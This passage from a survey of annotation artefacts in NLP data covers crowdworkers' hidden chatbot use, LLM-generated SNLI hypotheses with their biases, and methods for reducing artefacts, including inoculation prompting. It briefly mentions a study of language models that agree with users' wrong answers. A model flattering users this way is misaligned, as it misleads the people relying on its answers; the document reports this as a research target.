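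The example exaggerates the effect, because real training stops well short of this solution and a real reward model responds to many features at once. But it shows how ratings can turn a slight majority preference into a near-constant habit. The same mechanism could explain why text-davinci-003 assigns more than 99% probability to one survey answer when people within every group disagree. It also makes ratings a more plausible source of "delve" than demonstrations. Demonstrations alone would produce ChatGPT's rate of use only if their writers used the word about as often as ChatGPT does, and Juzek and Ward found no kind of English with a similar rate.

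### Telling the two stages apart

Most of these comparisons can't show which stage is responsible. Llama 2's chat model had been through both finetuning and preference training, so any difference from its base model could come from either. A developer who keeps the model from each stage can split the difference. If $m$ is some measured behaviour, such as average answer length, then

$$m_{\text{final}} - m_{\text{base}} = (m_{\text{sup}} - m_{\text{base}}) + (m_{\text{final}} - m_{\text{sup}})$$

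The first bracket is the effect of supervised finetuning and the second that of preference training.

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide the second comparison, which uses Tülu 2, a family of models based on Llama 2. They finetuned models of three sizes on the same instruction data, then trained each on UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers. The table shows the average length of the models' answers to AlpacaEval's requests.

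| Model size | After supervised finetuning | After preference training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1,248 | 1,437 | +15% |
| 13 billion parameters | 1,034 | 1,414 | +37% |
| 70 billion parameters | 1,011 | 1,414 | +40% |

Preference training made the answers longer at every size. Both versions of each model share a base model and instruction data, so neither can account for the increase. But GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so the table doesn't show whether human raters like long answers. Finding out who or what in preference training caused the increase requires a separate look at the data.

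The first bracket is harder to measure because a base model that can't answer in the expected format may seem to lack a behaviour, as in the tests with misleading hints.

The two stages also depend on each other. Raters can only choose among the answers they see, and most of the answers ranked by InstructGPT's contractors came from models trained on demonstrations. If every answer shared a trait, the raters could neither reward nor penalise it. A single team of contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the rankings, so even a perfect split between the stages would not separate the writers' influence from the raters'.

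Comparing groups of annotators within one stage measures the annotators' own influence more directly. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the ratings of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the whole team, and only about three points depended on having seen a particular group's ratings. The test can't detect a preference that the whole team shared, whether from its guidelines, its selection or its background. To detect one, a developer would need a second team with different guidelines or a different background to rate the same answers.

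## What happens when language models do the crowdwork

Since late 2022, crowdworkers have been able to paste tasks into a chatbot and submit its answers, and requesters have been able to use a language model instead of workers. In both cases, the dataset contains a model's writing patterns instead of a person's.

### Workers who use chatbots

A widely cited estimate of how often crowdworkers use language models to do their tasks comes from a small experiment in June 2023, reported in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words, which is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries.

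General-purpose detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero, for example, detected only six of ten summaries known to be by ChatGPT. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier. Most of its human examples came from a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed, in which crowdworkers had written 128 summaries for the same task. Its machine examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced from the worker guidelines. The classifier correctly labelled about 99% of summaries it had not seen, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it.

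For each of the 46 new summaries, the classifier estimated the probability that a chatbot had written it. It flagged 21 summaries (46%) with a cutoff of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cutoff of 98%. The published range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects only the choice of cutoff. Including sampling error widens the range to about 20% to 61%.

The researchers checked the classifier against a record of each worker's keystrokes. Five workers had typed their whole summary into the form, and the classifier labelled all five summaries human. Of 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, it labelled ten synthetic. Both results are encouraging, but five typed summaries are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would label all five correctly 17% of the time.

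In July 2023, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and again estimated that about a third of 168 summaries came from a chatbot (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined requests not to use a chatbot with technical obstacles to using one. The table shows the estimated share of chatbot summaries.

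| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use a chatbot | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimate by nearly half. But when workers got the request, the summaries that looked human kept slightly fewer of the abstract's key terms. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers with clear signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text from ChatGPT's interface, admitted it.

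The chatbot summaries were individually better, keeping 40% of the key terms compared with 31% for the human ones. But they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6 on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1 for the human summaries.

### Estimates from 1% to 84%

Later estimates of how many crowdworkers use language models vary widely with the platform and the task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in summer 2025. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted text as many times as there were open questions, or who said they had used AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been one person with several accounts.

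The flagged participants wrote longer answers to an open question about drone data (a median of 31 words, against 12), and their answers resembled each other more. These differences partly reflect the platforms, because 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all of the other 153 came from Prolific. But some answers are hard to explain without a chatbot. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 flagged participants named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the others.

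Xu and Malkin also tried disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk. Suspected chatbot use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

The lowest estimate comes from the most direct evidence. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses chat histories and paid-work records donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records cover 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Around 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over time.

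The true figure could be higher, because most people who donated histories also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't observe. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. The difference in tasks helps explain the gap between 1% and a third, because the donated records cover studies of all kinds, while summarising an abstract is especially well suited to a chatbot. Requesters who want workers to write text should expect a rate above 1%.

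Chatbot use was also concentrated among a few workers. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, although, judging from the published figures, even they used ChatGPT in only about 5% or 6% of their work. This concentration matters for datasets that a few people write. If one worker in 20 is a heavy user, a requester who hires 21 people, as Quoref's did, has a 66% chance of hiring at least one heavy user ($1 - 0.95^{21}$), and that person could write a thousand items.

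Requesters rarely penalise workers for using AI. In the donated records, they approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They paid the worker in all 60 cases where the study was known to forbid AI and they had reached a decision.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed model-written answers, and six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without special treatment. Nearly two thirds of the 44 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of chatbot use. This may miss many cases, since the participants Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of ten minutes and the others took six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

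### Three models rewrite SNLI

A model's habits are easier to study when the requester uses the model openly. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI worker guidelines, with minor changes to the output format. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the training captions, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. The expanded version, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), adds an analysis of social stereotypes.

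The two researchers checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand. They agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama 2's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% for SNLI. By this standard, GPT-4 was as accurate as the crowdworkers. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

They then trained a BERT classifier on each of the four datasets to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, and tested every classifier on all four. Guessing would give about 33% accuracy.

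| Classifier trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Hypotheses written by all three models revealed the label more often than those written by crowdworkers. After correcting for lucky guesses, the hypothesis alone is enough to identify 58% of the labels in SNLI and 94% in GPT-4's data.

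The models' clues are also cruder. A simple word-counting classifier limited to ten words scored over 60% on each model's dataset, but barely beat the baseline on SNLI. For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", a crowdworker wrote that there were two women in the living room, while GPT-4 wrote that two women were swimming in a pool. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. In the same number of pairs from the human data, the most frequent strong contradiction clue, "sleeping", appears about 1,700 times.

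SNLI had about 2,500 writers with different favourite phrases, whereas each new dataset had only one writer, a language model. SNLI's guidelines also discouraged workers from reusing the same sentence. The models could not follow this advice because they received each caption separately and had no record of their earlier sentences.

The sampling settings added to the repetition. Proebsting and Poliak used a temperature of 0.75, which changes a model's probability $p$ for each possible next token to

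$$p' \propto p^{1/0.75}$$

A token a tenth as likely as the model's first choice then comes up only about a twentieth as often as that choice, since $0.1^{1.33} \approx 0.046$. They also excluded the least likely tokens, which together make up about a tenth of the probability. Other settings would probably have produced more variety, perhaps with more mistakes.

### Why the models and the workers leave the same clues

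A classifier trained on human-written SNLI data scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human ones. GPT-4's hypotheses must therefore contain many of the same clues to the label as the workers' hypotheses, and more consistently.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 had learned from SNLI, which has been public since 2015. Proebsting and Poliak checked for copying by comparing each model's hypotheses with the workers' hypotheses for the same caption and label. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "People are outdoors" and "There are two women outdoors" share two of six distinct words, a similarity of 0.33. GPT-4's hypotheses averaged 0.20, and a manual review of thousands of examples found no sign that the models were paraphrasing SNLI.

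This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a model could learn the workers' methods without repeating their sentences. Collections such as FLAN contain SNLI, and a template that reverses the task trains a model to write hypotheses like the workers'. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to answer the question with models whose training data is public, such as OLMo, but those models could not write accurate entailed hypotheses.

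The shared guidelines are another possible cause. Their worked example gives "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. In Mistral's data, 99% of the hypotheses with a capitalised "There" are entailments, and "sitting" and "couch" are strong clues to contradiction. "Catch", which appears in the example's neutral sentence, is a clue to "neutral" in Llama 2's data. Each model received the example again with every caption, so the example may have influenced the models more than it did the workers. However, it doesn't explain the swimming pools in GPT-4's data.

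Finally, the workers and the models may have used the same easy ways to do the task. Like the workers, the models used general words for entailments, added purposes for neutral sentences and described conflicting activities for contradictions. Two of the most common clues to "neutral" in GPT-4's sentences are "to" and "for", the same words that Gardner and colleagues found most strongly linked to that label in SNLI. This explanation also fits the differences between the datasets. In contradictions, GPT-4 used swimming more often where the workers used sleeping, but both replaced one activity with another.

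The easy route probably accounts for most of the overlap, with the worked example adding a few particular words. But the easy route does not fully explain the 88%, because Llama 2 and Mistral had the same captions and guidelines, and the SNLI classifier scored only 70% on Llama 2's hypotheses and 65% on Mistral's. GPT-4 may have matched SNLI more closely because it made fewer mistakes, was more consistent, or had more of SNLI in its training data. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt. A better test would use several different worked examples and a capable model whose training data is known to exclude SNLI.

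They also acknowledge that a model trained on such pairs might still use the premise, as the models Srikanth and Rudinger tested usually did.

### Gender stereotypes in the rewritten data

Proebsting and Poliak also used pointwise mutual information to find the words most strongly associated with men and women in each dataset. They left out words that appeared in the caption.

| Dataset | Some words linked with "woman" or "women" | Some words linked with "man" or "men" |
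|---|---|---|
| SNLI | mascara, knitting, yoga, cakes | wrestling, poker, suits, cars |
| GPT-4 | oven, baking, dresses, shopping | suit, mowing, football, gym |
| Llama 2 | makeup, knitting, tea, socializing | golf, basketball, football, guitar |
| Mistral | baby, sewing, groceries, shopping | boxing, fighting, suits, football |

The stereotypes were much the same whether a person or a model wrote the text. There were exceptions, such as a link between "woman" in the caption and "scientist" in the entailed hypotheses that Llama 2 and Mistral generated. The results for race and age were unclear, partly because race and ethnicity appeared much less often in the models' text than in the workers'.

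A word had to occur with "man" or "woman" only three times to be listed, so some entries are weak evidence of an association. None of the ten words most associated with "man" in SNLI passed a significance test. About two thirds of GPT-4's 40 gendered words passed, which may again be because GPT-4 repeats itself. The four datasets also share their captions, so some of the associations may come from what the photos show.

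### Why choosing labels is different

Models do much better as labellers. In mid-2023, Veselovsky and colleagues cited studies in which models labelled text better than crowdworkers, and one in which a model outperformed experts. Sehgal and colleagues used the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna to decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to each submission. On a sample of 100 submissions, it agreed with human annotators with a kappa of 0.76. Nahum and colleagues had earlier used models to find mistakes in existing human labels.

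When an item has one right label, a labeller gets the best accuracy by always choosing the most probable label, but the same strategy works badly for writing examples. Suppose 20% of people would contradict a caption by saying that somebody is asleep, more than would choose any other idea. A model that always chose the most popular idea would put a sleeping person in every contradiction. Each sentence would be correct, but the dataset would be useless for teaching a model to compare two sentences.

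In a small experiment, Velutharambath and colleagues had a Qwen model list the themes in 127 survey answers that two of the researchers had already analysed by hand. The model found largely the same themes and two useful additional ones, but it listed many themes several times in slightly different words.

Model labels can still introduce artefacts. Repeated calls to the same model often produce the same mistake, which a majority vote can't remove. A model that almost always gives the same answer also hides genuine disagreement between annotators, and comparing its labels with the human majority labels won't reveal this.

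Comparisons between models and crowdworkers are also becoming harder to interpret, because if some of the crowdworkers paste their answers from a chatbot, the requester is partly comparing one model with another. Chatbots affect multiple-choice work too. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53% involved choices, ratings or other exact answers.

### Who supplies human data in 2026

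NLP researchers now rely relatively less on crowdwork. According to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), crowdsourcing accounted for 46.7% of the annotation tasks it examined from 2018–2021 and 25.0% of those from 2022–2025. The number of crowdsourced tasks still rose, from 358 to 476, but the use of other ways to recruit annotators grew faster.

AI companies increasingly buy data from professionals through intermediaries such as Mercor and Surge. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists doing this work, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

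The task has changed as well. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote requests that a user might make, each with an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. AI companies want such criteria because a computer can test whether code runs but has no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. The criteria let a model practise these tasks too.

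This arrangement removes some of the causes of the older artefacts. A professional with several hours has less reason to reuse a formula that takes 20 seconds, and nobody asks them to write a sentence to fit a label chosen in advance. Ideal answers for users can also be longer than answers written for automatic scoring. But hundreds of people still work from one set of guidelines, and any example in those guidelines could influence all of them.

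Some of the new contractors also use chatbots to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to people working on OpenAI projects, some with more than ten thousand contractors. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and lost their jobs for it. Mercor told Cox that it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches. According to an internal document, reviewers should not trust detection software and should instead judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for signs such as repeated words and very fast completion. Careful users may well go unnoticed as a result.

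Written criteria could also spread a habit further than written answers do. Suppose a lawyer includes the criterion "names the relevant statute" because it is easy to check. An ideal answer that names a statute gives the model one example to imitate, but the criterion affects the score of every answer the model tries for that task. If many lawyers include it, the model may learn to name a statute even when the user doesn't need one. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens, since the data is private and contractors often don't know whose model they are training.

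## How artefacts are found and reduced

People and language models both leave artefacts in the data they write, so replacing one with the other does not solve the problem. Developers can find and reduce artefacts during data collection, after it, during training, or once a dataset or model is finished.

### Changing what workers do

Requesters can show workers more varied examples, as the results of Parmar and colleagues suggest, but workers shown varied examples in Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki's study changed the meaning of more sentences. Requesters can also limit how many items each person writes. This stops one person's habits from dominating a dataset, but it does not remove habits that most workers share, such as writing "nobody" in contradictions.

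In *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*, Han, Kim and Oh (2020) tried to break such habits directly. Fifteen Mechanical Turk workers did the ordinary SNLI task, writing 45 sentences each. Another fifteen had to include a given word, chosen because the first group had rarely used it for the label they were writing for. A hypothesis-only classifier beat guessing by 18.9 percentage points on the first group's sentences and by 9.7 on the second's.

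However, the average time to write 45 sentences rose from about 24 minutes to 53, and four workers complained that some sentences felt impossible to write. A third group, who could choose from five words, took 38 minutes, and the classifier's margin for that group was 11.1 points. Each group wrote only 675 sentences, far too few to show whether the fainter clues had also disappeared.

### Writing to fool a model

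Another approach is to pay workers for sentences that a model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), workers saw a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and immediately saw an NLI model's prediction. If the model was right, they tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. At least two other workers checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and the writer earned a bonus if it passed. Three rounds, each against a stronger model, produced about 163,000 training examples, including many that had not fooled the model. The 3,200 test examples had all fooled it.

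A worker who writes "nobody" in every contradiction earns no bonus here, because the model has already learned that clue. The table shows the accuracy of two RoBERTa models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI and a fact-checking dataset, one given only the hypothesis and the other given the premise and the hypothesis. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Both texts |
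|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 71.4% | 92.6% |
| MultiNLI | 60.2% | 91.0% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 49.7% | 73.8% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 46.3% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 42.8% | 44.4% |

A model that sees only the hypothesis predicts the label less accurately on Adversarial NLI than on SNLI or MultiNLI, but still well above chance. In rounds 2 and 3, adding the passage raised accuracy by less than three points. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the test is difficult. It also means that the model could have achieved most of its accuracy on these items without reading the passage.

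The remaining clues seem to be new. A hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, so the old clues no longer helped. One trained only on Adversarial NLI scored between 41% and 51%. New clues could arise if many workers fool the model in the same way. For instance, if workers learn that the model labels sentences with "nobody" as contradictions, they may write true sentences with "nobody", and the word then becomes a clue to entailment.

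To check whether models learn individual workers' habits, Adversarial NLI reserved some workers for the test set and described the resulting differences as negligible. A RoBERTa model trained without the dataset scored about the same on the reserved workers' items (31.4%) as on the whole test set (31.1%). However, after training on all the data, it scored 49.7% on the reserved workers' items and 53.7% overall. The gap appeared only after the model had trained on other workers' writing, which suggests that it had learned some of their habits.

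Training on the new, adversarially written data also seems to have done little to reduce RoBERTa's reliance on the older shortcuts learned from SNLI and MultiNLI. Adding the data raised accuracy on the hard part of SNLI from 84.5% to 84.7%. The change was equally small on a test of misleading negation, and accuracy fell slightly on a test of misleading word overlap. The data helped much more with numerical reasoning, where accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6%.

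### Deleting what is easy to predict

Adversarial filtering removes predictable items from a dataset that already exists. The best-known version, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, then use it to turn every remaining item into an embedding.
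2. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each item by the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores and repeat, until too few items exceed a set threshold.

Filtering reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy on it from 92% to 62%. Models trained on the filtered data relied less on the word-overlap shortcut. On HANS items where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. Training on a random sample of the same size gave only 19.6%, so the gain came from the selection of examples.

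The drop from 92% to 62% does not measure how much of RoBERTa's success came from artefacts. AFLite's embeddings cover both sentences and come from a model that has already learned some NLI, so an item can be predictable because the embeddings capture the correct inference. For example, it is easy to infer that an animal is outdoors from a caption about a dog in a field, partly because SNLI's workers favoured the words "animal" and "outdoors", and partly because dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. Deleting the item removes a valid example of inference along with the artefact. Training on the filtered data gave slightly lower accuracy than training on the full set for questions about who did what to whom (69.9%, down from 72.6%).

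As with the contradictions containing "no" mentioned earlier, deletion can create a new artefact, even when some of the examples remain. In SNLI, "is sleeping" appears in about 3,214 contradictions and 523 other examples. Suppose a filter removes 95% of these contradictions because they are easy, and keeps all 523 other examples. The phrase then occurs in 161 contradictions out of 684 examples, or 24%. That is below the one third expected without bias, so "is sleeping" has become a clue that the label is not "contradiction". AFLite retrains its classifiers after every deletion, which should catch large reversals like this one, but it can still miss a clue that a linear classifier doesn't pick up.

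Wrongly labelled items may also survive filtering, since a good model will rarely predict their labels. If 5% of SNLI's labels were wrong, those items would make up 15% of the filtered set in the worst case, where all of them survived. But when Le Bras and colleagues deliberately reversed some labels in an artificial dataset, AFLite removed most of those examples.

### Mapping the dataset

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced a way to sort examples by how a model learns them. After each of $E$ passes through the training data, the developer records the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to an example's label. The example's confidence and variability are the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities:

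$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \mu)^2}$$

An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 has a confidence of 0.95 and a variability of 0.03, so it counts as easy to learn. One with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.26, so it counts as ambiguous. Examples whose probability stays low are hard to learn and often have wrong labels. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that easy examples are the most common kind.

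Such a map helps developers find errors, but it can't separate examples the model solves through an artefact from those it solves through knowledge. A contradiction the model can identify from the word "nobody" and a simple, valid inference both end up in the easy region. Developers can't simply discard that region, because although ambiguous examples contribute most to high performance, easy ones help training to work at all.

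### Editing one half of a pair

A developer can add a partner example that has the same clue but a different label, instead of deleting the original. In a pair by Román Jaimes, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" follows from a caption about two boys on a trampoline. A language model edited the caption to put the trampoline inside, which makes the same hypothesis false. A model that relies on the word "outside" will get one of the two wrong.

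Román Jaimes took SNLI examples containing any of the 20 phrases most closely tied to each label and had language models write and check 14,631 edited versions to pair with them. Further training on these pairs alone risked making the model forget its ordinary examples, so each pass through the data also included an equal number of randomly chosen SNLI examples. After this training, the model got both halves right on 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%.

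The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the editing style. The edits also leave a clue to the label. Román Jaimes aimed for each phrase to appear with its old label half the time, but NLI has three labels, and the procedure turns contradictions only into entailments. As a result, "nobody is", which had always appeared with "contradiction", now never appears with "neutral". A model given only such hypotheses, without their premises, could score 50% instead of 33%.

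Human-edited pairs have a mixed record as training data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that they helped no more than a similar number of ordinary new examples, and sometimes made models less robust. This may be partly because small edits add little variety. For sentiment classification, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports better results from freer rewrites than from minimal edits.

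The number of pairs matters too. In simulations reported in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), models given fewer than 100,000 counterexamples still failed when the proper signal appeared without the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues needed only 30,000 to improve BERT on HANS, but these closely resembled the test items. Edited pairs are more clearly useful for testing, where a few hundred can show whether a model changes its answer when it should.

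### Training alongside a biased model

Product of experts leaves the data unchanged. The developer first trains a biased model that can use only the shortcut, for example by showing it nothing but hypotheses. The main model then trains with the biased model's help, so that it has little reason to learn the same shortcut. If the main model gives label $c$ the probability $p_c$ and the biased model gives it $b_c$, the combined prediction is

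$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{p_c\, b_c}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}$$

Training lowers the loss of the combined prediction but adjusts only the main model, which then works alone at test time.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping" and the biased model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each. An untrained main model gives each label one third. If the correct label is "contradiction", the combined probability is 0.90 and the loss is 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so the main model learns little from this example.

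If the premise describes an empty bedroom, the correct label is "entailment". The combined probability of the right answer then starts at 0.05, which gives a loss of 3.00. The table shows the values once the main model assigns a probability of 90% to the right answer.

| Label | Main model | Biased model | Product | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0450 | 0.49 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.03 |
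| Contradiction | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | 0.49 |

The loss is still 0.72, so training continues to push the main model towards the premise.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested this and related methods on five tasks. The formula assumes that, for a given label, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the example. To test what happens when this assumption fails, they added a marker to MultiNLI that was usually a reliable clue to the label, and a second marker that showed when the first was random. The main model learned to cancel out the biased model whenever the clue was random. When used alone, it was therefore biased against the label suggested by the clue, giving it an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

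A variant that learns how much weight to give the biased model on each example gave 34.5%, close to the ideal. But such a variant can also learn to give the biased model no weight, and Clark and colleagues saw this on some tasks.

A related method trains the main model to represent the hypothesis in a way that stops a hypothesis-only classifier from recovering the label. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained models on SNLI this way and evaluated them on 12 other test sets. Accuracy rose on nine, usually by less than two points, but fell by 1.75 points on the hard part of SNLI, where the clues should matter least. They also note that some biases may be worth keeping if a model will only see similar data.

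*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports the most recent result for SNLI. Accuracy fell slightly, from 89.30% to 89.10%, while the share of answers matching those of a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The method gives less weight to training examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, rather than multiplying predictions as the title implies. Clark and colleagues treat this weighting as a separate and often weaker method.

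Even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the hypothesis-only model was right. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in others. The second figure can't be correct for this comparison, because a main model that is wrong on only 10.9% of items would then have to agree with the hypothesis-only model at least 46.8% of the time. If 45.8% is right, the new training brought agreement down to about the level a perfect model would show. But 45.8% is weak for a hypothesis-only model, since Román Jaimes got 61.6% from the same type, so there may be many clues it did not detect. The reported choice of weighting strength is also based on simulated results.

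### Naming the unwanted rule in the prompt

Inoculation prompting is designed for language models that take instructions. The developer adds a sentence to each training prompt, asking for the unwanted behaviour or stating the unwanted rule, and leaves that sentence out when the model is in use. If the prompt already accounts for the pattern in the answers, training puts less pressure on the model to produce that pattern in general.

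*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having Llama 3 8B Instruct score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The researchers selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and all others had a score of 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this pattern in the test data, so a model that had learned it would do badly. One of their inoculation prompts read "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

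They tried six such prompts and averaged at least ten training runs for each. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data, and even the worst did substantially better than adding a warning only at test time. Prompts that named the wrong category, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come simply from a longer prompt.

The prompts that worked best were those that most strongly made the model follow the rule before any training (a correlation of 0.90). Wichers and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Let $T$ measure how strongly a model follows the unwanted rule. Then

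$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

where $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the values with an ordinary prompt before and after training, $T_{\text{data}}$ is the level in the training answers, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the untrained model's level with the inoculation prompt. The factor $k$ is how much of the change carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose the data follows the rule at a level of 100, and the untrained model at 0 with an ordinary prompt and 80 with the inoculation prompt. If $k$ is 1, training adds only the missing 20, whereas ordinary training would add the full 100.

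The method requires the developer to know the rule in advance, and small changes in wording can affect how well it works. In a related experiment on models that agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In the restaurant experiment, the inoculated model was also more likely to follow the rule when a prompt stated it.

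Inoculation can also block wanted traits. When the training answers were both playful and empathetic, a prompt that asked for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers already tended to be empathetic. The same could happen with a prompt about general words such as "animal" in NLI, where the artefact and a real inference often occur together.

### Finding cues automatically

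Most of these methods need someone to identify the shortcut first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step. A language model reads training examples without their labels, proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and writes each one as a short piece of code. The tool runs the code on the data and keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate samples. It then checks whether a trained model favours that label even when the label is wrong. Finally, a language model edits the pattern out of real examples without changing the correct label, and the tool measures how much the trained model's prediction changes.

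The last steps matter because a clue in the data may not affect a model. UNMASK found ten patterns in MultiNLI. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One of the strongest clues in the data, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, affected neither model. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns in a version of product of experts. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa.

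In film reviews, the tool found predictive words but no sign that BERT relied on the ones it tested. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to classify. But an edit that preserves a review's sentiment will usually replace one positive word with another, so an unchanged prediction doesn't show that the model ignores such words.

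UNMASK finds only patterns that can be written as a line of code. When patterns occur together, it removes them in a single edit, which can exaggerate the effect of each. On a dataset of toxic comments, product of experts worked better with words chosen by simple PMI than with UNMASK's patterns (69.3% against 66.0% accuracy on the worst-performing group).

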